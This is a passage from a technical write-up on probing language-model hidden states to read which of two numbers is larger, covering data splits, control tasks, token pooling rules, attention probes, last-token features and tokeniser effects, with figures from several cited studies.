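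Yuchi and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on the order label. They also took the probed states from prompts without a worked example, but the models' answers from prompts with one. A correctness label has to come from the same prompt as the states, because the worked example can change the answer.

Adding more examples, up to five, with the right answer alternating between positions largely removed the bias in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but not in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A correctness probe also needs wrong answers to learn from, and Hindupur and colleagues' model gave none because it answered every two-digit pair correctly.

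### Splitting the data

All 16 prompts for a pair, and those for its matched partner, should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the probe can be trained on "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" and then tested on almost the same prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) similarly kept all states from one question in the same fold for its reasoning tasks.

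New pairs may still contain numbers from the training set. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so each number appears about 22 times in a set of 1,000 pairs. A probe could learn something about each number separately and apply it to new combinations. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-7B, statements clustered by features such as the presence of the word "eighty", which shows that such information can be prominent. Where the range allows, some numbers should appear only in the test set. Longer numbers make this easier, and Zhu and colleagues' addition problems went up to 10 digits.

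The researcher also needs a validation set for choosing the best token and layer, because choosing them by test score would inflate that score. Yuchi and colleagues used 8,000 problems for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing, and Zhu and colleagues split theirs 80/10/10.

A further test should use wordings and notations that were not in the probe's training data. Yuchi and colleagues found that their size probes transferred poorly between ordinary and scientific notation. They attribute the probes' low error on synthetic prompts to overfitting to specific formats, and say they should have randomly varied the wording and the worked examples.

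Evidence from question answering supports the same conclusion. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared truthfulness probes trained on different datasets and found that they transferred only when their weight vectors were aligned. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" somewhat overstates the result, but a probe that works on one set of questions may not work on another.

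### Control tasks and baselines

Shuffled labels show what score the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. For a crossed set, the researcher tosses a coin for each group of related prompts and, on heads, reverses the order label of every prompt in the group. The two orders of a pair then keep opposite labels. Over many repetitions, a probe trained and tested on these labels should average 50% on new groups, and a clearly higher average suggests that related prompts have leaked across the split. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, repeated its shuffled control 10 times and averaged the results. For regressions, it reported the proportion of the control's error that the real probe removes:

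error reduction = 1 − (error of the probe / error of the control)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the control, and 1 means it makes no errors. The same measure would suit probes for operand size.

Shuffling does not show how much a probe could gain by memorising individual numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this kind of memorisation on the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. On states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's slightly higher accuracy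 on the real labels may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise.

To adapt this to comparison, a researcher could give every number a random rank and train a probe to predict whether a has the higher rank. If the test pairs recombine numbers from the training set, the score measures how well a probe can do by memorisation alone. If all the test numbers are new, the probe can do no better than chance.

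Low selectivity does not prove that the real information is absent. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had appeared most selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random word labels. The paper questions the assumption that the states don't contain the answers to a random-label control. A state that identifies a word already contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random label.

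Zhu and colleagues used a control designed for numbers. For each addition problem with operands a and b, they generated a random number c with the same number of digits and trained a probe to predict it. The model never saw c, so the probe's error on c measures how well a probe can do from length alone. The probes read a and b much more accurately than c. At tokens before b appeared, the error in reading b was about the same as for c, as expected from the causal mask.

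The equivalent check for comparison is to train an order probe at the last token of a, before the model has read b. With matched partners, this probe should score about 50%. With random pairs, it may reach 75% from the size of a alone, so a probe at a later token has to beat that score.

If a probe reads states from several token positions, it may detect the position rather than the property being tested. Mehrafarin and Konstas took states from written reasoning and labelled each by whether patching it into a direct-answer prompt produced the right answer. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position. As a control, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with the real labels and 0.55 with the shuffled ones, so position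 explained little of the result. A comparison probe needs this control only if its label is more common at some positions than at others.

A baseline trained on the text alone shows how well surface cues predict the label. The baseline has to be simple, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could parse both numbers and score 100%. A logistic regression on digit counts, first digits, notation, units and position would be enough.

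Yuchi and colleagues generated their pairs separately for each length from 2 to 9 digits. If both numbers in a pair have the same length and random first digits, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they match gives the right answer 94% of the time. The seven order probes scored between 93.5% and 98.9%, so their overall scores alone do not show that they read much more than the first digits. The scores for close pairs are better evidence, because first digits help less there. All the probes lost accuracy on those pairs, but in four of the seven models they remained much more accurate than a comparison of the sizes read by regression.

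## Averaging over tokens, evenly or with learned weights

Yuchi and colleagues' probes read the order of two numbers at the last token of the prompt. A researcher who doesn't know which token holds the order might prefer mean pooling, because it includes all T tokens. But the average scales each token's activation by 1/T, and for comparison questions it can lose the order completely.

With a linear probe, averaging the states and scoring the result is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

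w·h̄ + b₀ = [(w·h₁ + b₀) + … + (w·h_T + b₀)]/T

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second form, which also lets the researcher plot a score for each token and easily calculate the loss from averaging.

### How averaging dilutes a signal

Suppose k of the T tokens carry the order. At each of these, the score is on average δ higher when a is larger than when b is larger. At the other tokens the order makes no difference. Every token's score also varies for unrelated reasons, with standard deviation σ and a correlation of r between any two tokens. A probe that reads one signal token separates the two classes by d = δ/σ standard deviations. In the average, the classes differ by kδ/T, and the standard deviation is σ√((1 + (T − 1)r)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

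d_mean = d × k / √(T(1 + (T − 1)r))

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a 20-token prompt where a single token separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, that token alone gives an AUROC of 0.98. If no other token carries the order and the noise is uncorrelated, averaging over all 20 tokens divides the separation by √20, which reduces it to 0.67 and the AUROC to 0.68. The table gives the separation for other cases, with the AUROC in brackets.

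| Tokens that carry the order | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.67 (0.68) | 0.21 (0.56) |
| 5 of 20 | 3.35 (0.99) | 1.04 (0.77) |
| 20 of 20 | 13.42 (above 0.99) | 4.14 (above 0.99) |

If noise is uncorrelated across tokens, averaging over all T tokens works better than reading a single signal token once the number of signal tokens, k, exceeds √T. With 20 tokens, five signal tokens are enough. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between tokens, 15 are needed.

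Averaging over a short fixed template reduces the separation less than these figures suggest. The causal mask makes every state before the first operand identical across prompts that open with the same words. Those states add no noise to the average, only a constant that b₀ absorbs. If only n of the T tokens vary between prompts, n replaces T in the formula. With 8 varying tokens out of 20, the separation falls from 3 to 1.06 instead of 0.67, and the AUROC is 0.77. The advantage is smaller for a crossed set because its openings differ.

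The formula also assumes a fixed w, but training can find a direction along which the signal token varies and the other tokens barely vary, which would reduce the loss. Whether it finds one depends on the number of examples, so the formula shows when averaging is risky but doesn't predict an exact score.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a severe failure of averaging in a different task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts, but 99.1% of those embedded in very long prompts full of code. The researchers had trained the probe and set its threshold on shorter prompts, which probably explains part of the failure. Comparison prompts vary little in length, so they avoid that problem, but averaging still dilutes the signal from the relevant tokens.

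### Why the average can lose the order

Dilution weakens the order, but a symmetry can remove it altogether. Suppose the model writes the size of each operand at that operand's last token, along the same direction u. The contribution of these two tokens to the average is

u × [f(a) + f(b)]/T

which stays the same when the numbers change places. In the running example, the sizes on a log2 scale are about 9.155 and 9.180, and their sum is 18.335 whichever comes first. The order label is 0 for one arrangement and 1 for the other. A probe that receives only this sum is therefore right on exactly half of a crossed set, and neither more data nor a more complex probe can help.

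This matters even when the two directions are not identical. Suppose their cosine is c and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The shortest weight vector that extracts f(a) − f(b) has length √(2/(1 − c)), so it amplifies the noise more as c approaches 1. The separation is √(1 − c) times what it would be if the directions were at right angles. With a cosine of 0.9, a separation of 3 falls to 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 before any dilution.

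How much this matters should depend on the layer. In Hindupur and colleagues' model, the directions for the two sizes overlap before layer 14, and the order appears in layer 15. Averaging over tokens in early layers is therefore likely to hide the order, while in later layers the main problem is dilution. This is an inference from their patching results.

Even after averaging, notation could reveal the order of the numbers, because the model may encode size along different directions in ordinary and scientific notation. If the number in scientific notation always came first, a probe on the average could compare it with the number in ordinary notation and get the order right. The crossed set prevents a linear probe from doing this by varying which number is in scientific notation.

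Some more elaborate rules also ignore the order of the tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which records how the dimensions of the states vary together across tokens and so keeps information that the mean discards. However, swapping two states does not change the result, and the same is true of taking the maximum.

Models such as Llama and Qwen add information about position only inside attention, so at layer 0 each state depends only on its own token. Because averaging ignores the order of the states, two prompts that differ only in the order of the numbers have the same layer 0 average, provided the tokeniser splits the numbers the same way in both positions. A mean-pooled order probe must therefore score exactly 50% at layer 0 on a crossed set, and any other score means there is a mistake in the data or the code.

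### Evidence from other tasks

The studies that most directly compare pooling rules test concepts such as tone, truthfulness and sentiment rather than comparison questions. They disagree about whether the mean or the last token works better. Whether the signal is spread through the text or concentrated in one place helps explain much of the disagreement.

In PoolBench, Agarwal tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity and hedging, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal trained and cross-validated logistic probes for each concept, in nearly every case on about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it. The table shows the average AUROC over concepts and models for some of the rules.

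| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average within each quarter of the passage, then across quarters | 0.7799 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 |
| One token chosen at random | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Mean of the last 8 tokens | 0.7605 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.7597 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.7475 |
| First token | 0.5018 |

The best-scoring rule is identical to the mean when a passage divides evenly into quarters. Otherwise the last quarter is at most three tokens shorter than the others, so the rule gives its tokens slightly more weight. This difference doesn't explain the 0.01 gap between the two, which is a reason to be cautious about other small gaps, including the 0.006 between the mean and the last token.

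The overall averages also combine concepts of very different difficulty. Six are so easy that their average AUROC exceeds 0.9. Four of the hardest score around 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Agarwal treats these scores as near chance. However, the positive and negative passages for these concepts were rewrites of each other, and scores can fall below 0.5 when near-identical passages with opposite labels are in different folds. On concepts of medium difficulty, the winning rule beat the last token by a larger margin, 0.042 to 0.113.

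The most informative row is the random token, which did about as well as the last token. The signal must be spread through the passage, because if a concept were visible at only one position, a random choice among 400 tokens would almost always miss it. Averaging hundreds of such tokens added only 0.005, which suggests that their noise is strongly correlated. According to the formula, averaging changes almost nothing when every token carries the signal and r is close to 1.

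Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a spread-out signal, sentiment, with a more local one, truthfulness. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of restaurant and business reviews. For truthfulness, they used questions followed by a true or false answer, and pooled only the answer's tokens. They chose the best probe direction for each pooling rule on one held-out set and compared the rules on another. The last two columns show the change in AUROC relative to the last token.

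| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

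After correction for multiple comparisons, the mean was significantly worse for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma, and the gains for sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because reviews express it throughout. The loss for truthfulness is also small. Under the normal model above, LLaMA's separation falls only from about 2.4 to 2.2. It would fall much further if one answer token carried the whole signal and the noise were independent across tokens. Averaging only over the answer probably helped, and including the question might increase the loss.

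EleutherAI compared mean probes with last-token probes on Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and found opposite results in two families of datasets. Mean probes generally did better in the MOSAIC family, which includes news topics, banking requests and product reviews. In the Neurons-In-A-Haystack family, a collection of features from an earlier probing study, last-token probes generally won. This pattern would make sense if the signal is spread across tokens in the first family and local in the second, but EleutherAI did not test that explanation. The choice of optimiser also affected the comparison, as mean probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW.

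Averaging over fewer tokens does not reliably solve the problem. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) averaged only the question's tokens in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On one dataset, this average was often as good as the last token at middle layers, or slightly better, but on another it was generally less stable and often worse.

Only the tokens from the end of b onwards can reflect both numbers, and therefore their order. The advantage that averaging has on long passages about tone or sentiment is unlikely to carry over to comparison prompts, so the case for averaging over the whole prompt is weak.

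### Taking the maximum instead

The maximum avoids dilution, since one strong token can determine the result. Researchers use the term "max pooling" for two calculations. PoolBench takes the largest value in each dimension of the states, which can combine numbers from many tokens into a vector that no token had. Sadeghi and Becker instead compute a probe score for every token and keep the largest. Their losses with this rule came from fitting the probe's direction to last-token states and then applying it to all the other tokens, where the classes may differ along other directions. They did not test a direction fitted to every token.

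Taking the largest score works well when a signal is present in one class and absent in the other. In the 20-token example with independent noise, suppose the signal token scores 3 standard deviations above the rest when a is larger, and the same as the rest when b is larger. The maximum then has an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the mean. But if the token scores 1.5 standard deviations above the rest in one case and 1.5 below in the other, the maximum's AUROC is only about 0.64, because the maximum doesn't reflect low scores. The signal for whether a or b is larger may well take this second form, since Hindupur and colleagues found neurons whose output is positive when b is larger and negative when a is. A researcher could train separate scores for "a is larger" and "b is larger" and subtract one maximum from the other.

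A maximum also produces more false alarms as a text gets longer, because every additional token is another chance for a high score. In the Gemini study, one probe that used maxima missed 0.4% of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 7.8% of harmless ones, while the mean probe flagged 0.5% of them. This matters less for short prompts of nearly constant length.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. For one head, meaning one set of weights over the tokens, EleutherAI's version computes

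α_i = exp(q·h_i + m·i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j + m·j)

s = Σ_i α_i (v·h_i)

The query vector q determines which states receive weight, the number m shifts weight toward earlier or later positions, and the value vector v turns each state into a score. A probe with several heads adds their scores. If q and m are both zero, each of the T tokens has weight 1/T, so the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe. As m grows, the probe approaches a last-token probe.

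In the 20-token example, suppose q·h is higher by 3 at the signal token than at every other token, and m is zero. The signal token then receives 51% of the weight and each of the others about 2.6%. With independent noise, the separation is 2.93, almost as high as from reading the signal token alone. The probe therefore recovers most of the separation that averaging lost, even with nearly half the weight on other tokens.

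To train such a probe for the order label, a researcher could adapt EleutherAI's procedure:

1. Save the states of every token at one layer, and split the data by pairs of numbers. EleutherAI used 80% of each dataset for training.
2. Set q to zero, so that the probe starts with no preference between states, and set v at random.
3. Try several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, using cross-validation on the training data. EleutherAI tried 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with five folds.
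4. Train q, m and v together by gradient descent. EleutherAI used 500 steps.
5. Score the finished probe on the test pairs and record which tokens received the weight.

*ReLope* (2026) similarly starts q near zero in a probe that predicts whether a vision-language model will answer correctly. This pooling step adds only one trainable number per dimension of the state.

On the MOSAIC datasets, EleutherAI's eight-head probes mostly beat mean probes, while single-head probes gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, even single-head probes beat mean probes, but eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, and the results were noisy. Since an attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe, the fact that it doesn't consistently do better suggests that the limitation is in training rather than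 in what the formula can express.

Learned weights are most useful when the position of the informative token varies. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's eventual multiple-choice answer from its partly written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, while attention probes succeeded. An attention probe is less useful in a fixed comparison template, because the researcher already knows where b ends.

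### Finding the informative tokens and layers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should not assume in advance that a signal about truth reaches the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", the truth of the statement first becomes available after "in the", and reading the full stop relies on the model carrying that information forward. They propose multiple-instance learning, which treats a text as a bag of tokens with a single label. A positive bag contains at least one positive token, and a negative bag contains none. Their method has three stages:

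1. Train a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on whole bags, so that it picks out the most informative tokens in the positive ones.
2. Relabel as positive the highest-scoring tokens in positive bags, but only in the part of the statement where its truth can be known. All other tokens become negative.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the relabelled tokens, ignoring which bag they came from.

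For a comparison question, the eligible part starts at the last token of b. The researcher would need separate classifiers for "a is larger" and "b is larger", because a prompt in which b is larger should have its own positive tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise train one classifier each for true, false and neither.

They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained on the last token did worse when applied to every token of a statement, while the multiple-instance probe did about equally well whether it read the last token or all of them, and transferred best to new topics. This supports training on all the tokens if the probe will read all of them. It is weaker evidence against using the last token, because the single-token probes had the same mismatch between training and use as Sadeghi and Becker's maximum. One of those probes, a three-class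 classifier, was comparable to the multiple-instance probe when both read the last token.

The choice of layer raises a similar problem. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) summarise the tokens within each layer, then combine the layer summaries into one vector. They compared three ways of doing both steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum of the token states or layer summaries. A scoring gate weights each state or summary x by tanh(w·x), where w is learned. Self-attention lets the states or summaries exchange information before pooling. The test datasets included IMDB, which contains film reviews, and ToxicChat, which contains toxic and harmless prompts. ToxicChat is scored here by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are toxic with the share of toxic prompts that are flagged.

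| Method | Added parameters | ToxicChat F1, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat F1, trained on other data | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 0.003 million | 73.53 | 53.33 | 94.07% |
| Scoring gate | 0.10 million | 80.49 | 64.81 | 95.05% |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.51 | 72.88 | 95.15% |

The learned methods helped much more with toxicity than with film reviews, where sentiment is probably spread through the text and direct pooling already did well. The gate gained about 7 points on ToxicChat with a small fraction of self-attention's parameters. But tanh lies between −1 and 1, so one token's weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another's. In a 20-token prompt, no token can receive more than 28% of the total weight. Combining all the layers also loses information about which layers make the comparison, which a separate probe at each layer would show.

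### What a flexible probe can compute for itself

For a test of understanding, accuracy is not the only concern. An attention probe can work out the order even if the model has not. Suppose the state at each operand holds the number's size f and also marks whether it comes first or second. Let one head have a query with q·h = λf, where λ is positive, so that the larger number receives more weight. Let its value vector give +1 for the first operand and −1 for the second. If the other tokens receive almost no weight and m is zero, the output is

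s = (e^(λf(a)) − e^(λf(b))) / (e^(λf(a)) + e^(λf(b))) = tanh(λ[f(a) − f(b)]/2)

This is positive exactly when a is larger. With two heads, one can read the size of a and the other the size of b with the opposite sign. A self-attention probe with 35 million parameters can do the same in many more ways. A high score from any of these probes over the whole prompt is evidence that the sizes are present, but not that the model compared them.

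Excluding the tokens before the end of b prevents the probe from combining separate operand states in this way. But a successful probe still doesn't show that the model made the comparison, because the activation at the last token of b may hold both sizes, and a linear probe can subtract one from the other.

Training the same attention probe at layer 0 measures how well it can do without the model's processing. Its position weights let it distinguish early digits from late ones, so it might compare the first digits, which gives the right answer for most pairs of numbers with equal length. Only an improvement over the layer-0 score can reflect the model's processing, and some of that improvement may come from better representations of the numbers' sizes.

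The learned weights can also lead the probe to other surface cues. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's probe gave weight to gendered words, which are the right evidence for a person's gender but would be a shortcut for predicting their profession. In a comparison prompt, a probe might put most of its weight on the exponent or on the word "or", whose position can reveal how many digits *a* has. The weights show which tokens the probe reads but not what information it uses from their activations, so a probe with heavy weight on the final 0 of 580 could be reading the order of the two numbers, the size of either one, or the last digit.

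More flexible probes also need more data. With 3,584 dimensions per state, a linear probe has 3,585 parameters. A probe with one attention head, including a position weight and a constant, has 7,170, and one with eight heads has 57,353. A crossed set of 8,000 prompts contains only 500 pairs of numbers, so even a single-head probe has far more parameters than independent examples.

An attention probe's results also depend on its random starting values, so a single run can mislead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* averages the scores of three runs. The Gemini researchers trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. This reduced their weighted test error by 0.008 on average compared with a typical run, which is less than the 0.039 difference between the best type of probe and the linear mean. Their attention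 probe missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts when it was trained only on shorter ones, and 1.3% after training on long prompts.

For comparison questions, an attention probe is more useful for finding a token to read than as the final test. The researcher can fit it on the training pairs, find the token that receives most of the weight, and train an ordinary linear probe there. If the linear probe does equally well on new pairs, its result is the better one to report because it is simpler. If the attention probe is clearly better than a linear probe at any single token, the attention probe may be combining the two numbers itself.

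## Reading the last tokens of the question

The last token of a comparison question is an obvious place for a probe, because its state can draw on the whole prompt and it is easy to find. In the running example, it is the colon after "A". However, the model also produces its answer from this state, so a successful probe could be reading either the order of the numbers or the answer the model is about to give.

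Evidence from other tasks supports reading the last token by default. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that this worked significantly better than taking the mean or maximum across tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. However, none of the alternatives used a direction fitted to all the tokens.

### Building the last-token feature

To build and test the feature, a researcher would:

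1. Write each question exactly as the model will receive it, including any space after the colon.
2. Run the model once on each prompt, without letting it generate an answer, and save the state of the last token after every layer. Skip any padding tokens that the software adds to make prompts equally long.
3. At each layer, train a logistic probe to predict the order label, with a penalty on large weights.
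4. Choose the layer that scores best on the validation set, and score only that layer's probe on the test set.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure but, to limit overfitting, reduces the state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before training each probe. It does this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. The order of two numbers may not lie along any of those directions, so it is worth training a probe on the full state as well. Hindupur and colleagues used a learned direction whenever the directions of greatest variation had little effect on the answer, and the size of *a* was one such case.

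### Using the last k tokens

The order may be easier to read a few tokens before the colon, so a researcher might want to read the last k tokens instead of only one. One option is to train a separate probe at each position. Hindupur and colleagues did this for the order at every layer and question token, using 2,000 prompts with 20% held out. Separate probes show where the order becomes readable. But four positions in a 28-layer model require 112 probes, so choosing the best one on validation data becomes more important.

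A probe trained at one position may also give misleading scores at another. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that truth probes trained on the last token gave confident labels to words such as "the" and "city", which appeared before the statement could be true or false.

Concatenation joins the last k states end to end and gives them to a single probe. With k = 4, the score is

s = w₁·h(T−3) + w₂·h(T−2) + w₃·h(T−1) + w₄·h(T) + b₀

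where T is the last token and each position has its own weight vector. A short average instead uses the mean of the four states, which is the same as requiring the four weight vectors to be equal. It works poorly if the order lies along different directions at different positions. It also dilutes the signal: if only one of the four tokens carries the order and separates the two classes by 3 standard deviations, the average separates them by 1.5 when the noise is independent, or by 0.95 when its correlation between tokens is 0.5. On the longer passages in PoolBench, averages over the last 4 to 16 tokens scored within 0.005 of the last token.

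For a model with states of 4,096 dimensions, the sizes are:

| Construction, with k = 4 | Inputs to each probe | Learned numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 4,096 | 4,097 |
| One probe per position | 4,096 | 16,388, in four separate probes |
| Concatenation | 16,384 | 16,385 |
| Short average | 4,096 | 4,097 |

A linear probe with D inputs and a constant can normally fit any labelling of D + 1 prompts perfectly. With 2(D + 1) prompts, it can still fit about half of all labellings. Yuchi and colleagues used a training set of 8,000 prompts. Without a penalty on the weights, a probe on one token could fit most random labellings of a set that size, and a concatenated probe could fit all of them. The concatenated probe's training accuracy is therefore meaningless, and the researcher has to tune the penalty on validation data.

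With concatenation, 2(D + 1) is 32,770 prompts, which would take about 2,050 pairs of numbers in the crossed design with 16 prompts per pair. More pairs would be safer, because the prompts for each pair are closely related. Reducing each state to 16 numbers before joining them would leave only 64 inputs, but with the same risk of discarding the order.

The evidence on concatenation comes from a different task, predicting whether a program written by a language model passes its tests. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, concatenated the states of the first and last tokens of either the response or the code, using four models and three datasets. The better of the two combinations beat the best single token in 7 of 12 cases, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.003. A recurrent network that read the state of every code token beat the best single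 token in 1 of 8 cases.

Klassert suggests that the states of neighbouring tokens are highly correlated, so additional tokens mostly repeat the same information. If that also holds for comparison questions, concatenating the states of several tokens will add little to the state of one good token. Separate probes for each token would still be useful for finding that token.

### The end of the running example

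Counting back from the end of "Q: Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? A:", each position adds something different.

| Place from the end | Token | What its state adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The colon | The whole prompt, and the answer the model is preparing |
| 2 | "A" | Nearly the same text, but the next token is a colon, so the model does not yet have to produce a number |
| 3 | "?" | The first sign that b has ended |
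| 4 | The final 0, or 580 as one token | The earliest possible order, along with the size and last digit of b |
| 5 | The 8, or whatever comes before 580 | Nothing about the order, because b is not complete |

A window of four tokens thus covers exactly the positions that could reflect both complete numbers. A longer window cannot reveal the order any earlier, but it can add shortcuts, which depend on the tokeniser.

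According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 handles numbers like the newer Llama models, while Llama 2 and Mistral handle them like Qwen. Some tokenisers also add a token for the space before a number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 99 takes one token in Llama 3, two in Qwen and three in Mistral, which adds one for the space.

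Suppose a researcher reads the last seven tokens. If 580 is a single token, the window reaches back to the exponent 2, the last token of a. A concatenated probe then receives the size of a at one position and the size of b at another, and can subtract them itself. If 580 takes three tokens, the window stops short of a. The test would therefore differ between the two models, even with the same prompt and the same k.

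A window that extends into b can also reveal how many digits b has. If each digit is one token, the sixth token from the end is a digit when b is 580 but not when b is 58.

Small changes at the end of the prompt also shift the window. Hindupur and colleagues' prompts end in a space, which is a separate token. If the running example did the same, the final 0 would be fifth from the end, outside a window of four. A chat template has a similar effect because it adds marker tokens after the question. Locating b by its characters in the prompt and using the tokeniser to find which tokens cover them, as Hindupur and colleagues did, is safer.

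### Evidence from mixed-notation questions

The main evidence for the last-token feature on comparison questions comes from Yuchi and colleagues, who trained an order probe for each layer at the final colon. They generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from 2 to 9 digits and converted one randomly chosen number in each pair to scientific notation.

The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of the models' stated answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the lowest accuracy the probe could have on the pairs the model answered wrongly, assuming that all of the probe's errors fall on those pairs.

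| Model | Stated answers | Probe | Probe on wrongly answered pairs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 92.9% |

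In every case, the probe recovered the order for at least 86% of the pairs that the same model got wrong. Stated answers generally became less accurate as the numbers got longer, but the probes did not. All the exponents were positive, so the results may not extend to very small numbers.

The probes performed better in later layers, where Yuchi and colleagues report accuracy consistently above 95%, although their overall scores for Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 are slightly lower. Regression probes for the size of each number became accurate only after several layers, and the order probes later still. This would make sense if the models work out the sizes before comparing them. But Yuchi and colleagues read the sizes at the numbers and the order at the colon, so the delay may partly reflect the layers the model needs to move information to the end of the prompt.

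Yuchi and colleagues also trained a regression at the colon to predict the log-ratio of the two numbers, log2(a/b). The sign of the prediction shows which number is larger. Using this sign was more accurate than reading the two sizes separately and comparing them, in every model and at every distance between the numbers.

This does not show that the model had compared the numbers. The log-ratio is log2(a) − log2(b), so a linear regression can do the subtraction itself, just as an order probe can. The regression could also be more accurate than two separate size probes, because it minimises the error in the difference directly instead of combining the errors of two predictions.

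The order classifier offers stronger evidence. In three models it performed about as well as the log-ratio regression, but in the other four it was much more accurate on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that these four models are presumably making the comparison. The difference in training loss is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because it was the same for all seven models and only four showed a clear gain. It could still contribute, since a logistic loss concentrates on pairs near the boundary, while a regression is also fitted to large ratios.

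The accuracy of the order probes, averaged over the first three layers, was still low, but it correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' stated answers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that information is more useful when it appears early, because more layers can then use it. They tested whether the link was causal by fine-tuning the models with the probe's loss.

The overall probe scores in the table correlate much more weakly with stated accuracy, at about 0.45. Llama-2-7B, for example, has the second-best probe but answers at about chance level. Even the early-layer correlation is based on only seven models. The two that answer most accurately are both from the Qwen family, so another feature of that family could explain part of the correlation. Position bias also lowers the stated accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, whatever their early layers contain.

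### Separating the decision from the symbol

The activation at the colon could encode which number is larger (b), which option to name (the second) or which symbol to print first (5, the first digit of 580). A probe for the order might succeed by reading any of these, as long as it matches the probe's labels.

Whether the symbol reveals the order of the numbers depends on the question format. Swapping the two numbers in the running example changes the order label, but the answer is still 580, so the symbol doesn't reveal the order in a set that shows each pair both ways. But in a question such as "Is 570 > 580?", the correct symbol always matches the order label. Lettered options cause the same problem if the first option is always A, because the letter then reveals the position.

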